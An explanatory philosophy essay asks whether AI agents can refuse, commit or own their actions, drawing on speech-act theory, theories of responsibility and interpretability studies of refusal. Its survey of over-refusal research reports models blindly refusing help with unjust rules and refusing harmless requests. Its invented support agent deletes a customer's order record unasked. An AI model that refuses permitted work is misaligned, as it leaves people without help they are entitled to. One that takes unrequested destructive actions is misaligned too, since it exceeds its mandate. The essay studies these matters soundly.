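# Can an AI System Refuse, Commit or Own What It Does?

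## What is being asked, and of what kind of system?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to hold conversations and carry out tasks such as looking up orders or editing files. People describe these programs in words normally used for people, saying that a chatbot refused a request, committed itself to a plan, promised a result or took responsibility for a mistake. Philosophers have detailed accounts of what it takes for a human being to do these things. People disagree about whether an AI system can meet those requirements, and they often mean different things by the same word.

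An invented example helps separate the meanings. An online shop runs a support agent. A customer writes that her parcel went to the wrong house and asks for the address of the customer who has it. The agent replies, "I won't share another customer's address." When she asks for a refund, it writes, "I promise you'll get a callback tomorrow." While tidying her account, the agent deletes the record of her order. When she complains, it writes, "I take full responsibility."

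### Three readings of the same words

Someone who says that the agent refused may be describing only its behaviour. The agent received a request, gave out no address, and replied in the words of a refusal, all of which can be checked in the shop's log. In this behavioural sense, the agent clearly also promised and took responsibility, because it wrote the sentences that people use to do so.

A more demanding claim concerns what produced the behaviour. On this production reading, refusing means not doing something because one has rejected the request. The customer would also see no address if the agent had no access to other customers' records, or if a filter removed the address from its reply. Neither would be a refusal, because neither involves rejecting her request. Likewise, a promise requires a sentence backed by a commitment, meaning a settled decision that lasts and guides later conduct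 until there is reason to drop it.

The words can also make a claim about standing. If the agent promised in this sense, the customer may now demand the call, and the agent wrongs her if no call comes. If it took responsibility, it is open to blame or owes her some repair. The log proves that the agent's command removed the record, but that alone doesn't establish that the agent is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, but may not be to blame because she had no reason to expect it.

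Much apparent disagreement about AI comes from people reading the question differently. A safety team that counts how often a model refuses dangerous requests may need only the behavioural reading. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to inferring agency from outward behaviour alone, because a system that merely mimics an agent would pass the test. A modern thermostat predicts temperatures and reaches its goals, but few people want to call it an agent. Their objection belongs to the production reading, which requires looking at the mechanism behind the behaviour.

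In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that looking at the mechanism would not help either. The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who assert or promise something take on commitments that others track and can challenge. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can question one's performance, sanction it, and withdraw one's entitlements. No capability could show that a system has such a position. Fenoglio accepts experimental findings that models can report on their own internal states with some success, though unreliably, but denies that these findings bear on whether a system has that position. On this view, an engineer's evidence of a stable internal plan is also irrelevant. The drawback is that the view depends entirely on the Brandomian account of commitment, since no observation of the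 system can count against it. Fenoglio says that this is by design, and leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

### Doing things with words

A promise is something a speaker does in speaking. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin discussed sentences such as "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Saying this in the right circumstances makes the bet rather than reporting one, and Austin thought it neither true nor false. Philosophers call acts of this kind speech acts, and they distinguish the content of an utterance from its force. For example, "you'll get a callback tomorrow" may be a prediction or a promise. Austin also distinguished two ways a speech act can go wrong. In a misfire, the act is not performed at all, as when the wrong person conducts a wedding. In an abuse, the act is performed but hollow, as when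 someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it. That person has still promised. Austin had a moral reason for insisting on this. If promising were an inward act, a cheat could escape a promise by pleading that the inward act was missing.

But saying the words is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a sleeper who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower but has promised nothing. The American philosopher John Searle held that "I promise" counts as a promise when the speaker says it seriously and literally and the other conditions for success are met. Some acts also need uptake, the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing, and a bet needs the other party's acceptance too. The support agent's sentence is hard to place between the promise of Austin's cheat, which binds him whatever his state of mind, and the mumbling of the sleeper, whose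 state of mind prevents it from being a promise.

### Three ways of being responsible

The American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of "responsibility" that matter for the statement "I take full responsibility." An act is attributable to someone when it expresses that person's character or values. Someone is accountable for an act when others may make demands of them and respond with blame or sanctions if the demands go unmet. Blame can hurt, so accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Susan Wolf gives the fictional example of JoJo, whom an evil dictator raised to be a sadist like himself. JoJo acts on values that are fully his own, but Wolf argues that it may still be unfair to hold him responsible.

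David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), added answerability, which means being open to the demand for one's reasons. The mother of a serial killer judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her caring is attributable to her because it shows who she is, although she has no reasons to offer for it. George's wife Martha hints before each anniversary at the gift she would like, but every year he misses the hints and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers. He is answerable because one can ask what he was thinking and learn from his reply what he considers important. When Martha finds proof of his affairs, she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees this as a case of accountability because George has broken a demand that defines the marriage.

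Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply under the same title, accepts only answerability as a kind of moral responsibility. She points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does and feels, yet nobody holds the sufferer responsible for it. So it cannot be enough that a trait explains conduct. She also argues that if an exasperated Martha had shouted at George about the carnations, the change would have been in her and not in him. Smith suspects that the mother's caring does rest on reasons, but admits that she knows no way to settle that case.

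The disagreement affects what we can conclude about machines. *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says he holds that an agent can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. An AI system with a stable character might then qualify for attributability even if blaming it made no sense. On Smith's view, if nobody can sensibly ask the system to justify what it did, it is not morally responsible at all.

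### How a language-model agent runs

The model at the centre of the support agent is a large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on sample conversations and on ratings or automatic checks of its answers. This later training gives the model the character of a helpful assistant that turns down certain requests. In an ordinary deployment the weights then stay fixed, so nothing the customer types alters them. The same weights serve thousands of conversations at once, and each run on one conversation or task is called an instance.

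Within an instance, the model works from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at one time. For the support agent, this holds the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any database searches. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draw is usually random, the same request can produce different replies. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, add that small changes in wording can change the output a lot. A single reply of "I won't share that" is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a stable disposition to refuse.

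Many recent models also write out reasoning before they reply. The customer may never see this text, and some systems discard it before the next turn. Suppose the agent concluded in its reasoning that her order was a duplicate, and the software then discarded that reasoning. When she asks why the record is gone, the model has only the deletion log and the visible conversation, so its explanation may be a reconstruction. The network's intermediate computations can also carry latent state, which is information the network uses without writing it out. Software commonly stores these computations to save time during a run, but it can recompute them from the same text.

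Everything else belongs to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, stored notes, schedules and permissions. The callback depends on the scaffold because a fresh instance will start tomorrow, and the promise will be in its context only if the scaffold puts a note of it there. Perrier and Bennett make the general point that the model is stateless and will not recall earlier commitments unless they are reinserted into its context. They conclude that language-model agents struggle to meet any standard account of agency, since each account presupposes something identifiable as the same agent over time. Their argument is strongest against a bare model called repeatedly with no history, a set-up they describe as unrealistic. They grant that the replies become more consistent once the history is included, but they credit this to whoever curates the text. That will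 not persuade someone who counts the notes and the scheduler as parts of the agent, and what to count is a separate question.

### Two starting points

Philosophers who agree on all these facts will still differ over whether the agent believed that the address was private, and much of what they say about refusing and promising follows from that difference. Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), began from systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. He later called this strategy the intentional stance: one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, and no further inner fact is required. This makes it fairly easy for a machine to count as a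 believer, but not automatic. If the support agent protects addresses when asked politely but hands them over when the customer rephrases the request, the strategy predicts its behaviour badly, and the case for ascribing the belief is weaker on Dennett's own terms.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, demanded more. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. By following the rules, he returns answers that nobody outside can tell from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since a computer running a program does the same thing, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Understanding also requires intentionality, the property by which a mental state is about something. This intentionality must be intrinsic, meaning that the state is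 about its object regardless of how an observer interprets it. Searle thought that when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are speaking metaphorically and extending our own purposes to our tools.

The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders can insist that his failure to understand doesn't rule out understanding in a second system running in his head. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to posit that system was the match of inputs and outputs, and whether such a match is enough for understanding was the point in dispute. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he claimed that a thinking machine needs causal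 powers equal to a brain's and that a program does not confer them. On Searle's view, better behaviour from the support agent is no evidence that it refused anything, whereas on Dennett's, consistent behaviour under varied questioning is the evidence that counts.

Other writers try to name something more specific that present systems lack, and three proposals recur. One is lasting memory. Kagan and colleagues rank systems by how they handle information: some only react, some keep an internal state but follow fixed rules, and some have rules that change with the system's past activity. They argue that agency requires the last of these, though it may require more. A deployed model with frozen weights seems to fall short, unless the growing context counts as a change in how the model processes later text.

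A second proposal is that the system must have state that cannot be reversed. The shop can restore yesterday's copy of the conversation and notes and carry on as if the promise had never been made, which nobody can do to a human promiser. The requirement cannot be that a promise must hold forever, since the person who received it can always release the promiser. Kagan and colleagues also require a "non-invertible" change, but they mean that the input cannot be worked out from the output, and a system of that kind may still be easy to reset.

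The remaining proposal, social recognition, is closest to Fenoglio's position. Under this proposal, the agent's promise depends on whether other people treat the agent as able to owe the customer a call.

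## When does a system's "no" count as a refusal?

On the production reading, a support agent that writes "I won't share another customer's address" has refused only if it withheld the address because it rejected the request. Applying that test requires an account of what rejecting a request is. Philosophers have said less about refusing than about promising. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, notes that Austin left refusal off his list of speech acts, and offers her own analysis.

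### Saying no as a speech act

On Caponetto's account, a refusal is always a reply to an open call, such as a request, an invitation or an offer, which gives the hearer a reason to do something but leaves the decision to the hearer. An open call also sets up a conditional obligation. If Matt asks Clare to take out the trash, she has to do it if she agrees, but saying no prevents that obligation from arising. Caponetto treats refusals as a family of speech acts that all block an obligation in this way but answer different calls. People reject proposals and simple requests, decline invitations, and refuse, in the strict sense, requests for permission.

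Only refusing in the strict sense requires authority. Matt's asking Clare to take out the trash is enough to entitle her to reject the request. But if he asks to borrow Anna's laptop, which is on Clare's desk, Clare cannot give or deny permission unless Anna has authorised her to. Caponetto distinguishes a simple request from a request for permission by asking who would act if the answer were yes. Clare would take out the trash, whereas Matt would use the laptop.

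By this test, the shop's customer made a simple request when she asked for the address, because the agent would have had to look it up and tell her. The agent needs no authority to reject that request. If she asks whether she may return some shoes a week late, she is the one who would act, and the returns policy belongs to the shop. The agent can therefore refuse her permission only if the shop has authorised it to answer such questions. Ordinary English uses "refuse" for all these kinds of "no", and so do people who say that a chatbot refused, so the wide sense is the relevant one here.

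Caponetto does not count saying no to an order as a refusal. When a general commands a private to fetch wood and the private says "No, I won't do that", the command has already created the obligation, so the private's "no" cannot prevent it. Caponetto calls this an announcement of disobedience. Whether an AI agent's "no" is a refusal or an announcement of disobedience depends on who gives the instruction. The customer makes requests, but the shop's standing instructions look more like orders. An agent that said no to those instructions would be announcing disobedience, provided that a program can be under orders at all and that its developer had not given it room to object.

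A deeper difficulty in applying this analysis to machines is that Caponetto writes about people and defines refusal by its effect on rights and duties. If nothing the agent says can put it under an obligation, its "no" blocks no obligation and is not a refusal in her sense. Fenoglio's view of commitment leads to the same result. The obligation might instead fall on the shop. Caponetto allows a person to reply on someone else's behalf, so if the agent's "yes" would have bound the shop, its "no" leaves the shop unbound, as a clerk's would. But the refusal is then the shop's, and we still don't know whether the agent itself rejected anything.

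### Four conditions

An agent has itself refused only if it understood the request, was able to comply, had a reason not to, and acted on its "no". Caponetto's analysis supports some of these conditions better than others.

A refusal is a reply to a request, so a system can refuse only if it understands what is being requested. Searle would deny that any program meets this condition. On Dennett's view, an agent that won't give a customer other people's addresses but readily corrects her own address understands much of what she is asking.

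Caponetto sets a weaker ability requirement. In an example she discusses, Amanda invites Brian to a party without knowing that he is under house arrest, and he replies, "Sorry, I can't." Caponetto argues that he has declined successfully, because declining an invitation requires only that one can stay away. So a person can perform the speech act of refusing without being able to comply. The production reading still requires the ability to comply, since an agent with no access to the address isn't withholding it. The relevant ability is physical, so Brian has it even though the law forbids him to leave his house. Similarly, a model that training has made very unlikely to disclose an address can still disclose it, but a model with no connection to the customer database cannot.

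A bare "no" is enough to turn down an offer, and Caponetto does not say that a refusal needs a reason. People also refuse for silly reasons. But someone who rejects a request must have something that counts against it, even if only a passing mood. If the agent's "I won't" came only from an unlucky random draw of the next token, nothing counted against the request.

The reasons a model states for refusing are weak evidence of what produced the reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies that did not comply by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules, and only 1% claimed that the model lacked the ability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, often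 using a stock phrase. Training in how to word a refusal could explain this difference. The study examined only the text of the replies, so its figures cannot show whether ethical considerations had any effect on the outcome.

Finally, a refusal has to guide what the speaker does, though it need not control anyone else. In Caponetto's example, a patient who refuses to let others release her health information has refused even if they ignore her and release it. Li and colleagues report that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, and they classified those replies by what the model did. We can compare such a reply to Austin's insincere promise. The model uses the words of refusal and may even perform the speech act, but it has not refused in the production sense. It is also disputed whether the hearer must recognise the "no" as a refusal.

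### Five ways of saying no

The shop could use a keyword filter to stop its agent from giving out addresses. This is ordinary software that scans each message for phrases such as "customer's address" and answers any match with a fixed apology. The filter doesn't understand the request, so it would also block a customer who wrote, "You have the wrong customer's address on my parcel." If anyone refused, it was the people at the shop who wrote the list. Caponetto allows that a refusal can come before the request it answers, as when someone says no to a marriage proposal she sees coming. The filter is like a "no junk mail" sign on a door, which a householder uses to refuse junk mail before it arrives.

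A classifier, a second trained network that reads the exchange and blocks the agent's reply if it scores the reply as unsafe, is harder to categorize. It may distinguish requests much more finely than a list of keywords does. But suppose the model had already written out the address when the classifier blocked the reply. The model complied, so it did not refuse. The classifier can only pass or block a reply, so it could not have answered the customer. Li and colleagues encountered this case for 2% of their prompts, where an error message reported that a safety filter had blocked the request. They excluded these from their analysis, remarking that such a response is "not even realized in the model's voice". Someone who counts the model and the classifier as one system could say that the system had the address, detected a problem and withheld the address, but they would need a separate argument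 for counting the two as one system.

A model that has learned to decline comes closest to the ordinary idea of refusing. Asked for an address that is in its context, it could write the address out but instead writes "I won't share that." Its behaviour also varies with the content of the request. The model can still be refusing if it declines only because its developers trained it to. A clerk may keep addresses private only because her employer trained her to, and she still refuses when she withholds one. Whether the model refuses depends on how its disposition to decline works now, rather than how it arose, and in particular on whether it declines because of something it has detected about the request.

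In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation in its chat application, as a last resort with persistently abusive users. The user may not have asked for anything that the model's leaving would answer, but leaving could still count as a refusal on Caponetto's analysis, because she allows for unspoken calls. For example, a crowd in Edinburgh starts singing "Auld Lang Syne" on New Year's Eve, and everyone takes their neighbours' hands except Jason, who pulls his back and shakes his head. No one asked him, but the proposal is implicit in the custom, and he refuses it with a gesture. A chat contains a similar standing proposal to keep talking, which a model could reject by leaving. Closing the conversation also has a clear effect, since the user can no longer continue in that thread, although they can open a new one.

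In tests, experimenters have given models a way to leave abusive conversations, but it is doubtful whether the abuse is the reason a model leaves. It may merely be responding to the mention of an exit in its instructions. To find out which, the experimenters would have to offer the same exit in pleasant conversations too, and describe it in several ways. If the model left only the abusive conversations, however they described the exit, that would be good evidence that the abuse was its reason.

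Agents can also stop partway through a task. Suppose the shop asks its agent to delete 300 old customer records, and it halts after 120. If it used up its allowance of computing time, lost permission to edit the database, or wrongly concluded that it had finished, it did not refuse. But if it stopped because some of the records belonged to customers with open complaints and deleting them would destroy evidence, it seems to have refused after first accepting the task. Caponetto says that Jason tacitly agreed to hold hands by joining in the singing, and then turned his acceptance into a refusal. An agent that explains why it is stopping does something similar. One that stops without a word is more like a private who says nothing and never fetches the wood. The shop would have to look at the agent's reasoning and log to find out whether it had rejected the task.

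### What happens inside the model

Whether a "no" from a model that has learned to decline counts as a refusal depends largely on whether a reason produced it, and researchers have looked for evidence of this inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Researchers can average the hidden states for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states along which the two kinds of request differ. They compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

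In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own refusal. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two signals are hard to tell apart. The team therefore studied harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused.

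They read the hidden states at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At each place, they computed the average state μ for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then gave each mistaken case, with hidden state h, the score

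s = cos(h, μ of refused harmful) − cos(h, μ of accepted harmless).

A positive score means that the case lies nearer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the user's request, the harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly scored as harmful, and the harmless ones that it went on to refuse mostly scored as harmless. At the end of the whole input, the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model would refuse. (In Llama 2, this second grouping appeared only in the later layers.)

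So a model can register that a request is harmful and still comply. It can also refuse one it has registered as harmless, probably for some reason other than harm. Grouping alone doesn't show that the network uses these signals, but Zhao and colleagues also strengthened each one artificially and asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. With the harm signal strengthened, the models tended to say that it could. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to leave their answer at "No".

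Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar separation in Sarvam-30B, a larger model for English and the main Indian languages. Such models often comply with a harmful request in a less widely used language after refusing it in English. They compared 100 harmful prompts with harmless counterparts in six languages and found that the model detects the harm in the Indian languages too. In the middle of the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

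They then compared the hidden states of refusals with those of compliant replies. The difference was small in the early layers and very large in the last ones. Averaged over the languages, it was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The model therefore seems to detect harm in much the same way in every language but to become inconsistent later, when it produces the refusal.

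Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the harm signal causally influences whether the model refuses, even though the harm and refusal signals are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so the angle shows only that the signals don't overlap. A later layer can still use the harm signal to produce the refusal signal. The preprint examines one model in depth, and because that model writes out its reasoning first, the details may differ in models that don't.

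#### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also say no when they don't know something. If the customer asks for the phone number of a courier who doesn't exist, "I can't provide that" reports an inability. If she asks for a real courier's private number, the same words may express a refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network treats these cases differently. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and a near-identical version of each that it should answer. They tested six models, three standard and three with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

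For each kind, they subtracted the hidden states for the answerable version from those for the version that the models declined. The two resulting directions were quite similar, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this is no further evidence of a shared mechanism, because it follows from the cosine. Two unit vectors with cosine c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along their midline, which would be 0.71 even if they were at right angles.

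A different test showed that the overlap is lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the safety refusals from their answerable twins, and it sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80 to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on the knowledge cases sorted the safety cases correctly only 58 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal also diverged sharply in the last layers, where the part they shared favoured words such as "sorry" and the part that differed separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

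Son and colleagues call this process "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and only later specifies the grounds. If that is right, it is a problem for the view that models refuse for reasons, because it suggests that the "no" comes first and the reason follows as a justification. But the late divergence may only be the network selecting the wording. The lopsided transfer was already present in early layers, so the network was treating the two kinds differently well before the end. And something about the prompt, either the missing courier or the private number, must have set off the refusal, since the near-identical version did not.

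In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap. Earlier researchers had argued that a single direction carries refusal. Joad's team computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unqualified professional advice, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a human being. They used versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion weights. For Gemma, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or ability.

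Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies were designed. Son and colleagues matched their prompts closely in topic and wording, and reported results from the layer where agreement was highest. Joad and colleagues took their prompts from different collections, so differences in subject could have made the directions less similar. The teams also agree more than one would think from their numbers. When Joad and colleagues broke the hidden states of Gemma and Llama down into simpler features, they found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features tied to a particular subject or style, such as legal disclaimers or a curt "I don't understand".

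These findings make it harder to identify refusal directly from a network's internal activity. The shared core is active both when a model rejects a request and when it lacks the knowledge to meet it, so the core can't be what makes a "no" a refusal in the philosophical sense. It may only prepare the network to write a reply that declines. Better evidence would show that a representation of what is wrong with the request helps produce the "no". Zhao and colleagues, and Kompella and Mahajan, provide some evidence of this for harm, but also clear cases where the link between the representation and the "no" fails.

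### Blind refusal

Harm is a fairly simple reason to say no. Upholding a rule is a more demanding one, because some rules don't deserve to be followed, such as a landlord's rule that discriminates against tenants with children or a rule change that an employer applies retroactively. Models regularly decline to help people get around rules, and *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines whether they decline less often when the rule is a bad one.

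They call a rule "defeated" when something undermines the obligation to obey it, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. The body that imposed the rule may have had no right to do so, perhaps because it seized power or acted outside its jurisdiction. The content of the rule may be indefensible, arbitrary or out of date. A sound rule may be applied unfairly, perhaps to some people only or with no chance of appeal. Or the rule and its application may both be fine, but a particular person has a compelling reason to break it, such as an emergency or a conscientious objection. A control group contained rules that were just, legitimate and fairly applied. The researchers combined these categories with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords, churches and clubs.

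A language model wrote the 1,290 cases as informal requests for help. Each user wanted practical help breaking the rule, because the model being tested could have helped write a complaint without helping anyone break it. Automatic checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the method of evasion gave the tested model a separate reason to decline. Two human reviewers later approved 98% of a sample of 200.

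The researchers sent the cases to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged each reply and counted it as helping only if the user could act on the advice. Flat refusals counted as refusing, and so did replies that offered sympathy or pointed to official channels. The judge also recorded whether the reply examined the reasons against the rule or took the rule for granted.

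The models refused 75.4% of the requests about defeated rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the requests about good rules, so the quality of the rule made some difference. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and less often when the user had a justified exception (22.7%). Many requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. This does not explain all the refusals, because the models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests.

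Some models helped far more often than others. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about defeated rules, and turning on reasoning made almost no difference. Grok-4 helped with 58%, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade good rules, so it was mainly more permissive. Pattison and colleagues judged Claude and Gemini the best, though no model often helped people evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade good ones.

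The model examined whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the replies about defeated rules, and in 56.5% of the replies that refused. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. This goes somewhat beyond the measurement, because the judge marked a reply as examining the rule whenever the model treated the question as open, even if it decided in the rule's favour. Human reviewers also found that the judge applied this mark too readily, but was right 96% of the time when it withheld it. The more secure finding is that over 40% of the refusals were fully blind, meaning that the model never considered whether the rule had any claim on the user.

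The same percentages imply that the models helped in about 26% of the replies that examined the rule and about 23% of those that did not. This small gap suggests that thinking about the rule's legitimacy had little influence on whether the models helped. But these figures pool all the models, so a permissive model that helps without examining the rule could hide a stronger link in the others.

A model might also have a good reason to decline after conceding that the rule looks unjust, because it has only the user's side of the story. The test cases made the facts clear, but a model in use can't check whether the landlord really discriminates. A cautious adviser might say, "You may well be right, but I won't help you get round the lease, and here is how to challenge it." In *Blind Refusal*, a summary for general readers in the Philosophy of Computing Newsletter, two of the researchers say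 that Claude and Gemini often considered how trustworthy the person asking was. The judge also found that about 70% of the replies that did not help mentioned some harm separate from breaking the rule, although the researchers think that figure is too high. At least some of the refusals that look unresponsive to reasons may therefore have been given for a different reason.

### Shallow dispositions and habits

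In a 2025 paper cited by Pattison and colleagues, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that current training gives models "shallow behavioral dispositions" without a genuine capacity to deliberate about norms. If this is true of refusal, a model has learned which requests to turn down, what it writes about justice or harm has little to do with whether it refuses, and its "no" does not rest on a reason. *Blind Refusal* found that examining the rule had only a small effect, which fits this view, as does Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refused some harmless requests.

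One reply is that people often refuse out of habit. A vegetarian at a buffet turns down the meat stew without deliberating, and may have forgotten the arguments that first persuaded her. A bank clerk declines to read out a stranger's balance while thinking about something else. Both have refused. If every refusal required fresh moral reasoning, people would rarely refuse anything.

This reply works as long as the habit still depends on the reason behind it. If someone tells the vegetarian that the stew is made of soya, she may take some. Models show something similar in simple cases. Before settling on their final prompts, Son and colleagues had 269 matched sets that had passed automatic checks. In 213 of them (79%), all six models declined both prompts that they should decline and answered both near-identical ones. The prompts were deliberately clear-cut, and half the models had extra training,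 but a disposition to refuse that stops when the reason for refusing disappears is responsive to that reason. When a model declines to discuss Harry Potter's criminal history, the sort of question researchers use to test for excessive refusal, the habit no longer depends on the reason behind it.

The vegetarian once accepted the argument against eating meat, while the model's developers chose its habits, but this difference doesn't rule out refusal. Parents teach children never to get into a stranger's car, and a child who says no to a stranger has refused, even if she has never thought about why. The more important difference is what happens when the rule is a poor guide. As she grows up, the child can learn that the rule has exceptions, such as getting into an ambulance driven by a stranger. The models in *Blind Refusal* did worst on exceptions. There is a fair case that they refuse plainly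 harmful requests for a reason. They may still be refusing when they turn down someone with good cause to break a rule, but often without considering what the rule is for.

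## What makes a decision a commitment?

A commitment is a decision about what to do later, so it has to last, while a refusal can be over in one reply. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon by Friday evening, and on Monday the agent settles on Friday's 9 a.m. flight. Whether it has committed itself to that flight depends on how Monday's decision affects what it does for the rest of the week.

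### Deciding and preferring

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of such decisions in the 1980s. He argued that an intention is a distinct state, not just a strong desire combined with a belief. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes intentions in Bratman's sense as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. A desire to take the 9 a.m. flight competes with other desires, but an intention to take it controls what the agent does, so the agent books the seat when the time comes unless something makes it reconsider. An intention also resists reconsideration, so the agent doesn't reopen the question each time it sees a new fare.

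Intentions also shape further planning, and *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists several ways they do so. Once the agent intends to book the 9 a.m. flight, it has to work out how the woman will reach the airport. It can't also plan a breakfast meeting for her across town. It has to check whether the booking went through and, if it failed, be ready to try again.

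A second agent might never settle on a flight, but compare every route to Lisbon afresh each time it runs and find each time that the 9 a.m. flight scores highest. Its log for the week could be identical to the first agent's. But if a rival fare had dropped by two pounds on Wednesday, the second agent would have switched, and it might have switched back on Thursday, so it would be unwise to book a taxi based on its choice. *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) ties commitment to this kind of difference, namely whether an agent would still intend the same thing if circumstances got worse.

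A language model computes every token afresh from the text in front of it, but it need not be the second kind of agent, because that text can include Monday's decision. If the recorded decision affects the model's choice on Wednesday, beyond the effect of the fares that first supported it, the agent has some of the stability that Bratman described. An experimenter could test this by deleting the line that records the decision, leaving the fares in place, and checking whether the agent's choices become less stable.

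The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which intending to do something means already being in the process of doing it, rather than being in a state that comes before the action. On that view, an agent that has begun to look up fares may already be getting the woman to Lisbon. We would still need to know what keeps it working toward that goal.

### When to let go

A commitment that nothing could end would be a compulsion, so an account of commitment has to say when an agent may drop one. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made those conditions explicit in a formal logic. Their central idea is the persistent goal. In a shortened form of the notation that Creel and colleagues use, an agent has a persistent goal that φ when

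C(Lφ) ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ ([B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ)] before ¬C(Lφ)).

C marks what the agent has chosen, B marks what it believes, and □ means "always". Lφ means that φ is false now but will be true at some point, and "p before q" means that if q ever comes true, p comes true first. The whole formula means that the agent has chosen that φ will come true, believes that it hasn't yet, and will not give up that choice until it believes either that φ has come true or that it never will. For the travel agent, φ might be "the user has a seat on the 9 a.m. flight".

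The computer scientist Munindar Singh found that this definition leaves out effort. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the travel agent must eventually drop its goal. The definition lets it do so only after it comes to believe that the woman has her seat or that she never will. If it never comes to believe that she will never have her seat, it must come to believe that she has it, and if its beliefs on the subject are always correct, she does. The logic therefore guarantees the booking even if the agent does nothing to make it. Creel and colleagues repair this by adding an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever. Unless the agent drops the goal or concludes that it is impossible, at some point it must form a plan that it believes will work and start on it.

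Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having the persistent goal of having just done it, which requires the agent to believe that it hasn't just done it. Singh also noticed that, by this definition, an agent that has just pressed "Book" could not intend to press it again. Creel and colleagues answer that people intend actions for the sake of results. Someone who rings an alarm twice rings it the second time to warn whoever is within earshot by then, so the two rings have different aims.

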